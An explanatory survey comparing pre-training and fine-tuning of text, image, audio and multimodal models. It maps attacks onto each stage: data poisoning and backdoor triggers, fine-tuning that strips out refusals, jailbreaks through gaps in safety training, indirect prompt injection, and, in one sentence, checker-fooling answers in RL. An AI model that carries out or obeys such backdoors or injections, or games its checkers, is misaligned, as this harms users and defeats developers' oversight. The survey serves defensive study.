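# Pre-training and Fine-tuning of Generative Models, and the Attacks That Target Each Stage

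## Basic terms of training and of attacks on it

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, audio or video after learning from a large number of examples. Chatbots, image generators and synthetic voices run on generative models, which developers usually train in two stages. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a very large corpus, mostly without human labels. Fine-tuning is any further training of the pre-trained model, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset.

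The two stages are open to different attackers because different people supply the data and control the model at each. Someone who can edit a web page may be able to insert text into the pre-training corpus. A contractor who writes example answers may be able to tamper with the fine-tuning data, and anyone who downloads a finished model can train it further. This section defines the terms needed to compare such attacks, first for what training does to a model and then for an attacker's goals and capabilities.

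### How one training text changes a model

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, according to *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023). Tokens are the whole words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. A training example is one item of data the model learns from, such as a web page, a question with its answer, or an image with its caption.

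A language model takes some text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model gives each word a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

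We can extend their example by supposing that the training data contain the text "So long and thanks for that". The loss measures how badly the model predicted this text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The model gave "that" a probability of 0.08, so the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. If the text had ended in "all", to which the model gave a probability of 0.44, the loss would have been about 0.8. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct word a probability of 1.

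Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter, and it shows how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose. A gradient step moves every parameter a small distance the other way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \lambda \, \nabla L$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, *L* for the loss and λ for the step size. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the four scores as if they were the model's only parameters. The derivative for each score is then the word's own probability, less 1 in the case of the word that actually came next. With a step size of 0.5, one step gives this:

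| Next word | Score before | Probability before | Derivative | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | −0.92 | −0.04 | 0.14 |

One step on a single text has raised the probability of "that" from 0.08 to 0.14. Two more steps on the same text raise it to 0.34, making it the most likely of the four. Training data is worth attacking because the calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the text or why.

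In real training, the model computes the scores using many layers of weights that all inputs share. Each step adjusts all those weights, so a text about one thing can shift predictions about similar things. Developers also average the loss over a batch of examples before each step, so any one text has only a fraction of the influence it has in the table. Pre-training and the simplest kind of fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples of the desired output, use the same loss.

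Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 12, which is the uncertainty of choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

### Data poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by inserting or altering training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters directly and then lets others use the model. Both definitions follow *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

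Poisoning can make a model worse in general or change its answers on one chosen subject. It can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be a phrase in a prompt or a small square of white pixels in an image. The attacker writes texts in which the trigger comes before the output they want. Gradient steps on those texts raise the probability of that output after the trigger and, if the attack works as intended, hardly change it elsewhere.

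As Vassilev and colleagues point out, a good trigger is rare in ordinary use, since otherwise users would keep setting it off and somebody would notice. This rarity also helps a backdoor go undetected in routine testing. A developer can run thousands of test prompts and see only normal behaviour because none of them contains the trigger.

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. For a backdoor, those inputs contain the trigger. If 180 of 200 such prompts produce the behaviour, the rate is 90%. The rate can mislead on its own. For example, if a backdoor is meant to switch a model from English to German, a model that answered every prompt in German would score 100%, but it would have an obvious fault rather than a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this language switch in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant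 Number of Poison Samples*. They therefore also measured how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it did so when the prompt contained something that only resembled the trigger.

Some planted behaviours cannot be scored as simply present or absent. For a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50.

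### Poison count and poison rate

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data. The poison rate is their share of that data. For a single corpus of fixed size, either figure gives the other, and it hardly matters which one a researcher reports. Once corpora of different sizes come into it, the two part ways, as some invented numbers show:

| Documents in the corpus | Poison rate if the attacker plants 100 documents | Documents the attacker needs for a rate of 0.1% |
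|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100,000 |

Growing the training corpus protects a model from an attack only if the attacker's documents must make up a certain share of the corpus, because the attacker then has to produce more of them as it grows. If a certain number of documents is enough, growth doesn't help, and collecting from more sources may even give the attacker more places to plant one.

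For backdoors, the evidence from Souly and colleagues favours the count. They planted 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens in all, in the pre-training data of models of several sizes. For a model with 600 million parameters that came to 0.0035% of the training tokens. For one with 13 billion parameters, which trained on over twenty times as much clean text, it came to 0.00016%. The backdoor worked about equally well in both. (These rates are shares of tokens. A share of documents can be quite different if the poisoned documents are unusually long or short, so a rate needs its unit.)

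Researchers who study general damage, rather than backdoors, do work with the poison rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pre-training tokens, a larger share than backdoor studies use, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law, Cε^a, so doubling the poison rate multiplied the damage by 2^a. The exponent was not a whole number, and it varied with model size and training length. Each poisoned model had the same token budget as the clean model it was compared with, so the rate and the number of poisoned tokens rose together, and the result does not show that the rate matters rather than the count.

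Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor, an effect that neither number captures. Researchers had expected it to weaken a backdoor or at worst leave it unchanged, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases of strengthening in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, on 5,000 poisoned examples. Each prompt asked for a list of numbers and contained a particular user name, which served as the trigger. The answers came from a copy of the same model instructed to reply only in German, though the lists contained no German.

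After training on those 5,000 examples alone, the model never answered in German. Adding 100,000 clean lists without the name lowered the poison rate from 100% to just under 5%, but raised the attack success rate from 0% to 72%. The model still never answered in German when the prompt lacked the name. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps also produced no German answers, so longer training did not cause the increase.

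The proposed explanation is that every example in the poisoned set is a number list with the trigger, so the data cannot show which of the two goes with German. Clean lists without the trigger would remove this ambiguity, so training would attach the behaviour to the trigger.

The number of poisoned examples still mattered in these experiments. One experiment used obsolete bird names as the poison to plant a 19th-century persona. Google's Gemma-3-4b-it model showed the persona in 77.3% of responses to the trigger with 600 poisoned examples, but in only 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size.

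This does not necessarily conflict with the finding about 250 documents. In those pre-training runs, the poison was mixed with plenty of ordinary text without the trigger, which provided the contrast from the start. These results do mean that a poison rate alone is not enough to describe an attack well. A good description also includes the number of poisoned examples and what the clean data looked like. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could also wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

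### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can change and what they know. Vassilev and colleagues supply standard terms for all of these except who the attacker is.

NIST distinguishes four goals of attacks. An attack on availability disrupts other people's access to timely and consistent output, for example through a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. An attack on integrity makes the system fail at its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants instead, such as insecure code from a programming assistant. An attack on privacy obtains restricted information, which includes a company's secret weights and model design as well as personal details in the training data. Misuse, which NIST lists only for generative models, means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system, for instance so that it helps with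 something dangerous. In misuse, the attacker is often the system's own user, and the people at risk may be outsiders.

What the attacker can do falls under four capabilities:

- Training data control is the ability to insert or modify some of the training examples. Data poisoning depends on it.
- Model control is the ability to modify the parameters, either in a downloaded copy or through a fine-tuning service that a company offers online. It allows model poisoning, and also further training that strips out a model's refusals, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention.
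- Query access is the ability to send inputs to a finished model and see what comes back.
- Resource control is the ability to modify documents or web pages that a system reads at run time, while it is answering.

Training data control and resource control are easy to confuse because the same web page can provide both. If a developer collects the page for a training corpus, its text changes the model's weights, and the effect can appear in any later conversation. If a chatbot only fetches the page to answer a question, the text influences that answer but does not change the weights.

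Attacks are also classified by what the attacker knows, separately from what the attacker can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data, design and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the normal interface reveals. Everything in between is gray-box. Researchers study white-box attacks more because they are the hardest test of a defence than because they are common. By the strict definition, an attacker who downloads a model's weights but doesn't know its training data is still gray-box, despite having complete control over that copy. An attacker who plants pages on the web has some control over the training data but may know nothing about the model that will be trained on them, which may not exist yet.

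The language-switching backdoor, for example, is an attack on integrity, because the model still works but answers in the wrong language. The main capability it requires is training data control, and the attacker needs little knowledge of the model. The backdoor does nothing until its trigger reaches the finished model, so the attacker must also have query access, control something the system will read, or choose a trigger that other users will eventually type.

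## How pre-training and fine-tuning differ in text, image, audio and multimodal models

Five features distinguish pre-training from fine-tuning: the starting weights, the objective, the data source, the amount of data, and who does the training. Typically, all five indicate the same stage.

| Mark | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random numbers | The weights of a pre-trained model |
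| Objective | Predict a hidden part of raw data, such as the next token | The same, or prefer one answer to another, or score well with a checker |
| Source of data | Mostly the public web | Examples that someone chose or wrote for the purpose |
| Volume of data | Often trillions of tokens or billions of images | From a few images to a few million examples |
| Who does the training | A developer with a large computing cluster | The same developer, a customer, or anyone with a copy of the weights |

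Vassilev and colleagues describe pre-training followed by fine-tuning in generative models of text, images and audio, and in multimodal models, which work with several kinds of media. They add that a fairly small number of foundation models (pre-trained models that other developers build on) support a wide range of products. One organisation therefore often pre-trains a model and another fine-tunes it.

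The starting weights are easy to check but do little to tell training stages apart. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes a finished model as a chain, M_post[M_mid[M_pre[M_rand]]]. Random weights go into pre-training, the result goes into a middle phase, and that result goes into a final one. Every phase after pre-training starts from trained weights, so the distinction depends mostly on the other four marks.

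### Text models

In pre-training, a language model minimises the next-token loss from the previous section, averaged over a text of *T* tokens:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each term is the log of the probability the model assigns to token *t*, given the tokens before it. The text itself supplies the correct token at each position, so nobody has to label the data, and developers can train on any text they can collect.

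Commercial developers usually describe their data only in outline. The Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, publishes its data in full. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and release the data, the code and the weights from every phase. Their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, went through six phases:

| Phase | Objective | Volume | Main sources |
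|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Next token | 5.9 trillion tokens (5.5 trillion for the larger model) | Web pages 76%, academic PDFs 14%, code 7% |
| Mid-training | Next token | 100 billion tokens per run | Synthetic problems, answers and code 58%; filtered web pages, PDFs and code 42% |
| Long-context extension | Next token | 50 or 100 billion tokens | Mid-training data 66%, long documents 34% |
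| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Next token, on example answers | About 2.3 million examples | Public collections of prompts, with most answers from two other models |
| Preference training | Preferred answer over rejected one | 200,000 pairs | Answers from a large and a small Qwen 3 model |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward from a checker | About 105,000 prompts | Public prompts, with answers from the model itself |

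The recipe is a year old but still current. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer open model trained in the same six phases, in the same order, followed by a seventh.

The web part of the Olmo 3 corpus began as 252.6 billion documents. Automatic filters removed 84.6% of them for faults such as spam phrases, heavy repetition or non-English text. Removing duplicates cut the remaining 38.8 billion to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the documents for quality, and the team sampled the best ones more often, up to seven times each. The training data included about 3.2 billion web documents, nearly all written by people outside the team and far too many for anyone to read more than a tiny fraction.

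Mid-training is a phase between pre-training and fine-tuning that keeps the pre-training objective but uses less, higher-quality data. The Olmo team saved question-and-answer and chat data for this phase, partly because there was too little of it to matter among trillions of tokens. The phase used less than 2% as many tokens as pre-training, but it raised the smaller model's average score on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8 and its coding score from 19.8 to 31.9. These phases used sequences of 8,192 tokens, and long-context extension then trained the models to handle up to about 65,000 tokens at once.

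SFT usually keeps the same loss but counts only the tokens of the answer. For a prompt *x* and an example answer *y*, it is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The model receives the prompt as input but isn't trained to predict it. Some prompts for Olmo 3 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so the public supplies text at this stage too. Most of the answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters and train them further).

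In preference training, the model learns from comparisons between answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of several answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who help with preference selection.

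Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no second model to score the answers. For a prompt with a preferred answer *y*_c and a rejected answer *y*_r, its standard loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π_θ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy made before this phase began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

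At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the bracket becomes 10 and the loss falls to about 0.31. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the answers, it can fall even while both become less likely, provided the log-probability of the rejected one drops more.

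The Olmo 3 team built its 200,000 preference pairs without human judges. It took the preferred answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model would generally do better. Further SFT on the larger model's answers had made Olmo 3 worse, but after training on the pairs, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 66.2 to 70.7.

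Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose results a program can check. The model writes a group of *G* answers to each prompt, and the program gives each answer a reward *r*. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x,y_j)$$

Suppose two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Gradient steps make the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, with limits on how much one step can change these probabilities. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the Olmo team drops all eight answers.

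For mathematics, the checker compares the result with a reference answer, and for code it runs tests. About a fifth of the Olmo 3 prompts were general chat, where no program can verify an answer, so another language model scored the answers between 0 and 1 instead. The phase is therefore only partly RLVR in the strict sense.

On a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, the larger model took about 47 days to train through the first three phases and about nine through the last three. Ettinger and colleagues estimated that the base model accounted for over 90% of the computation. After the release, they continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, which raised the competition score from 72.5 to 78.1.

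### Image models

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, a program takes a picture *x*₀, picks a noise level *t* and mixes in random noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number ᾱ_t is close to 1 when there is hardly any noise and close to 0 when there is hardly any picture left. The model receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption *c*, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

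$$L_{\text{noise}} = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

Take a single pixel with the value 0.6, noise of −0.5 and ᾱ_t of 0.64. The noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.18. If the model predicts noise of −0.2, the squared error is 0.09. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. (Many systems work on a compressed version of the picture, and many newer ones predict a direction from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. They still learn from pictures with captions.)

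The pictures used to train image models often come from lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, which a German nonprofit released in 2022, has 5.85 billion entries, each with an address and a caption but no picture. Anyone who trains on it downloads whatever the addresses serve at the time, so an outsider who controls an address can change the training data. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight image generator, was trained first on a broad part of this list and later on a subset that a program had rated as attractive. That later phase closely resembles mid-training in text models.

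Users typically fine-tune an image model to teach it a style, an object or a person's face. DreamBooth, a method from researchers at Google, needs only about three to five pictures of the subject, with captions that use a rare word as its name. The loss is still the error in predicting noise. Pre-training and fine-tuning an image model therefore often share the same objective, but pre-training uses roughly a billion times as much data.

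Users often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the model's own weights unchanged. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to a weight matrix *W*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* and *A* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. An adapter therefore takes few resources to train and is small enough to share as a separate file, and people often use adapters made by someone else.

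### Audio models

A recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements, often 24,000 or more per second, and such a long list is awkward to model directly. One solution is to use a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. A model can learn to produce spectrograms with much the same methods used for images, and a separate program turns the spectrograms into sound.

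The other solution is to turn sound into discrete tokens with a neural codec, a network that compresses audio into entries from a fixed codebook and can rebuild the sound from them. At one common setting, Meta's EnCodec produces 75 frames per second of eight tokens each, or 600 tokens per second. A speech or music model can then learn to predict these tokens much as a language model predicts text tokens.

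Microsoft's VALL-E, a speech model from 2023, was trained on about 60,000 hours of English recordings. At 600 tokens per second, that is about 130 billion tokens, far fewer than in a large text corpus. Most of the recordings had no transcripts, so Microsoft used a speech-recognition program to produce them.

To adapt a pre-trained audio model, a developer trains it further on recordings of one speaker or on one genre of music, usually with the same loss as in pre-training. VALL-E can also imitate a speaker without fine-tuning, using a three-second clip in the prompt. The user needs only query access because the model's weights don't change.

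### Multimodal models

A model that answers questions about pictures often has an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Contrastive training is a common way to make one. The trainer takes a batch of *N* pictures with their captions, and two networks compute a similarity *s*_ij between every picture *i* and every caption *j*. The loss is low when each picture is most similar to its own caption:

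$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

This is the softmax from the previous section with captions in place of words, and τ controls how sharply it favours the best match. A second term matches captions to pictures in the same way. OpenAI trained CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, on 400 million pairs from the internet in 2021.

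LLaVA, an open model from 2023, joins an image encoder to a language model through a small new layer, which converts the encoder's output into a form that the language model can process like tokens. Its developers first trained only this layer, on 595,000 captioned pictures. In the next stage, called visual instruction tuning, they trained the layer and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions, conversations and descriptions about pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated those examples from captions and the positions of objects, without access to the pictures.

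LLaVA combines an image encoder pre-trained by one organisation with a language model pre-trained by another, and connects them with a layer whose weights start out random. The finished model therefore depends on two pre-training corpora that its developers did not collect.

Other models train on mixed media from the start. Meta's Chameleon (2024) turns each image into 1,024 tokens from a codebook and applies the next-token loss to sequences of text and image tokens. The first of its two pre-training phases took up about 80% of the training. The second gave the first phase's data less weight and added higher-quality datasets, much as mid-training does. Its developers then fine-tuned the model on selected examples.

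Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on over 10 trillion tokens of text and over a billion images, but no audio or video, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The sources include web pages, licensed datasets, physical texts, synthetic data, and conversations that users reported as feedback or otherwise allowed the company to use. The totals include both web pages and preference data, so they do not show how much data each stage used.

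### Phases on which the marks disagree

Mid-training is the most common borderline case between pre-training and fine-tuning. Like fine-tuning, it starts from trained weights and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. But it keeps the next-token objective of pre-training, and the original developer normally runs it before anyone else has the model.

Developers don't use the word "mid-training" consistently. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the developers of Phi-3.5 used it for adding long documents and more languages, while those of OLMo 2 used it for a change of data combined with a shrinking step size. The order of phases also varies. Ettinger and colleagues report that Meta extended Llama 3.1 to long texts before mid-training,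 Alibaba extended Qwen 3 afterwards, and the developers of GLM 4.5 waited until after SFT. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) proposes a middle phase of reinforcement learning, which abandons the shared objective that Tu and colleagues treat as typical.

If training is divided into only two stages, mid-training fits better with pre-training, because the same organisation runs both with the same loss. It still deserves a separate entry in a security review, because more than half of the Olmo 3 mid-training data was synthetic, so people other than those who could edit web pages could also have influenced it.

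Continued pre-training on a company's documents is a form of fine-tuning, despite its name. For example, a bank might download an open-weight model and train it on internal manuals with the next-token loss. Pre-training uses the same objective, but here training starts from existing weights, the data is private and modest in volume, and the bank, rather than the original developer, does the training. All of these are characteristic of fine-tuning.

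Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, distinguish mid-training, which keeps some general data in the mixture, from continued pre-training, the extreme case with none. In models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, they compared training on a mixture containing 20% code with switching later to code alone. After fine-tuning, the models trained on the mixture predicted code better and had lost less of their general ability. A similar comparison for mathematics gave the same result. However, training on the mixture also began much earlier, and they found elsewhere that timing matters, so the general data may not explain the whole difference.

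Synthetic data can be used at either stage without changing which stage a phase belongs to, but it makes the source of the data more complicated. When one model writes the training examples for another, the source includes the people who chose the prompts, the model that wrote the answers, and indirectly the data that model was trained on. The Olmo team deleted SFT examples that mentioned other developers or whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, which suggests that the examples carried traces of the models that wrote them. Such a filter removes only the traces it is designed to detect. The number lists in the previous section contained no German, yet they could still train a model to answer in German.

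In RLVR, the developer supplies prompts and checkers instead of a fixed set of answers, and the model writes the text it learns from. The number of prompts therefore greatly understates the amount of training data. If the model wrote eight answers of 10,000 tokens to each of the 105,000 Olmo 3 prompts, one pass would produce 8.4 billion tokens. RLVR is a form of fine-tuning because it starts from pre-trained weights, even when a developer skips SFT and applies it directly to a base model, as the Olmo team did for its RL-Zero models. The person who writes the checker has as much influence as the person who writes the example answers in SFT, since an answer that fools the checker earns the same reward as a correct one.

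### Whether to keep two stages

*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues for recognising an intermediate stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, and a two-stage division also seems too simple for Olmo 3, which has six phases. A stronger objection is that the usual summary, that pre-training provides knowledge and fine-tuning provides behaviour, is at least partly wrong.

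*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens, counting mid-training as the last part of pre-training. For some models, about 1% of the tokens came from added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. When asked to choose between a safe and an unsafe action, the model without these documents chose the unsafe one 45% of the time, and the model with them 9%. After the same SFT and DPO, with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the figures were 34% and 9%. The documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, which made the test easier, but before fine-tuning the gap was similar on questions that had no matching documents. Adding the documents only during mid-training produced most of the benefit. Pre-training data can therefore shape how a model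 behaves, even when the relevant data is a small portion added late.

The difference in scale between pre-training and fine-tuning may also shrink. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extrapolates from fitted trends and concludes that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as total budgets grow. But in the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share rises at first and then falls. It is therefore too early to assume that fine-tuning will soon use more computation than pre-training, but it should not be defined as the stage that uses less.

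Dividing training into two stages makes sense because access to each stage differs. Pre-training a large model takes a big cluster and a corpus too large for anyone to read through, and it usually happens once. Fine-tuning can happen many times and in many places, with data that a person might be able to inspect, and the people doing it may have no connection to the original developer. This distinction applies to image adapters as well as chatbots, whereas a six-phase scheme built around text doesn't fit both equally well.

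The terms "pre-training" and "fine-tuning" are therefore useful for identifying who can interfere with training, but not what a model learns at each stage. Where the five marks conflict, the source of the data and the identity of the trainer matter most for security. For example, two mid-training runs may share a name and a loss function, but if one uses filtered web pages and the other uses another model's answers, a defender has to check different suppliers.

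## What it means for an attack to target a training stage

Saying that an attack "targets" pre-training or fine-tuning can mean that the attacker acts during that stage, that the attack exploits something the stage produced, or that the harm appears then. Vassilev and colleagues use the word in more than one way. They separate attacks that target training from attacks that target a deployed model according to when the attacker acts. But they also write that attackers can later target SFT and RLHF, meaning that attackers can try to undo the results of fine-tuning, possibly long after it has finished.

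### Three questions to ask of any attack

Most attacks target different stages depending on which of these meanings is used. In the table below, a stage's "product" means whatever the stage left in the weights, such as a memorised phone number or a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | Which stage's product the attack exploits | When the harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|
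| Poisoned web text | Before a developer collects the text for pre-training | Pre-training | In use, if the effect survives fine-tuning |
| Poisoned preference data | While people or models compare answers for fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | In use |
| Safeguard removal by fine-tuning | In a new round of fine-tuning, on a model that already has safeguards | Both: it removes refusals to reach knowledge | When someone uses the altered model |
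| Poisoned downloaded model | Before the victim downloads it | Whichever stage the attacker tampered with | After the victim builds a product on it |
| Extraction of training data | Usually after all training is over | Whichever stage used the data, often pre-training | As soon as the private text comes out |

Safeguard removal shows why a single stage label is not enough. The attacker does their own fine-tuning, separate from the developer's, to remove refusals that the developer's fine-tuning produced and get at knowledge that came largely from pre-training.

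Extraction normally involves no interference with training. The attacker queries a finished model until it repeats text it memorised. Vassilev and colleagues mention an exception, in which an attacker used a fine-tuning service to bring out personal information from the pre-training data. That attacker acted during fine-tuning to exploit what the model had memorised in pre-training.

In every row, the harm appears once somebody uses the model, so its timing does little to distinguish these attacks. The timing does affect how long a defender has to find the problem. Poisoned web text may sit in a corpus for months before anyone releases a model trained on it, which leaves time for an inspection.

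### How NIST connects attacks to stages

Vassilev and colleagues link attacks to the access that makes them possible. Developers of foundation models scrape data from many public sources, which exposes them to data poisoning. Companies often build products on models that third parties trained or fine-tuned, which exposes them to model poisoning. An attacker who controls a model's weights can carry out both model poisoning and fine-tuning circumvention.

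The taxonomy does not sort attacks neatly by training stage. Besides the poisoning of pre-training data, it lists poisoning of instruction data (the example answers for SFT) and of preference data, because developers may deliberately collect both from large numbers of people. A poisoned model from a third party may be a pre-trained model or a fine-tuned one. The taxonomy lists fine-tuning circumvention under model control and misuse, not under training-time attacks, even though this attack consists entirely of training.

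### The boundary with jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around a model's restrictions. In prompt injection, untrusted text overrides the instructions that the application's developer gave the model. The injection is indirect if the text comes from a third party, for example in a web page or document that the model processes for a user. According to Vassilev and colleagues, many such attacks work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in the data.

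None of these attacks changes the weights, so we can distinguish them from attacks on training by checking whether the same input would work on a model whose training the attacker had never touched. A jailbreak would still work, but a backdoor trigger would do nothing unusual. By this test, an awkward case in the taxonomy, a backdoor whose trigger works as a universal jailbreak, is an attack on training. Although the attacker types a prompt at the end, the prompt works only because somebody tampered with the training earlier.

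Some jailbreaks exploit gaps in safety fine-tuning. Vassilev and colleagues call the cause mismatched generalisation, which occurs when an input falls outside the safety training but within the model's capabilities. For instance, pre-training might cover dozens of languages, while the examples of refusals are mostly in English. The model may then answer a request in a less common language that it would refuse in English.

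Such a jailbreak targets fine-tuning in the sense that it exploits a weakness in the model that stage produces, and a developer might repair the weakness with broader safety training. But the attacker acted only on the finished model, so there is no reason to look for a culprit among the people who wrote the fine-tuning data.

The word "poisoning" doesn't reliably mark this boundary either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) uses it for training data, but *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) uses it for material that agents read while they work. An article on defence AI by ExecutiveGov, a US trade publication, treats both planted training documents and indirect prompt injection as data poisoning.

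### Tay, a chatbot that learned while in use

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it down about 16 hours later, after users had led it to post racist and other offensive messages. Vassilev and colleagues call this the first real-world poisoning attack, since Tay kept updating from its conversations. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) also classifies the incident as data poisoning.

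That is probably only part of what happened. Many of the offensive posts came from users telling Tay to repeat what they wrote. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built in this feature or Tay learned it. If it was built in, those posts required no learning, and the users were attacking a finished model. Other posts didn't depend on the feature. For example, Tay answered a question about the Holocaust by denying that it had happened, and users may have taught it to say such things.

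To the extent that Tay learned from users, it was in training and in use at the same time, and one message could be both a query and a training example. Whether an input belongs to a training stage therefore depends on whether it changes the weights, not just on when it arrives. Tay already worked when users began talking to it, so this learning was closest to fine-tuning. Developers who train on users' conversations today also let users supply training data, but they have time to filter it first.

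### The Pravda network, which can reach a model by two routes

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. A French government agency, Viginum, exposed it in February 2024, and it published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The sites were so awkward to read that the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suspected that they were meant mainly for machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", as it recounts in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*

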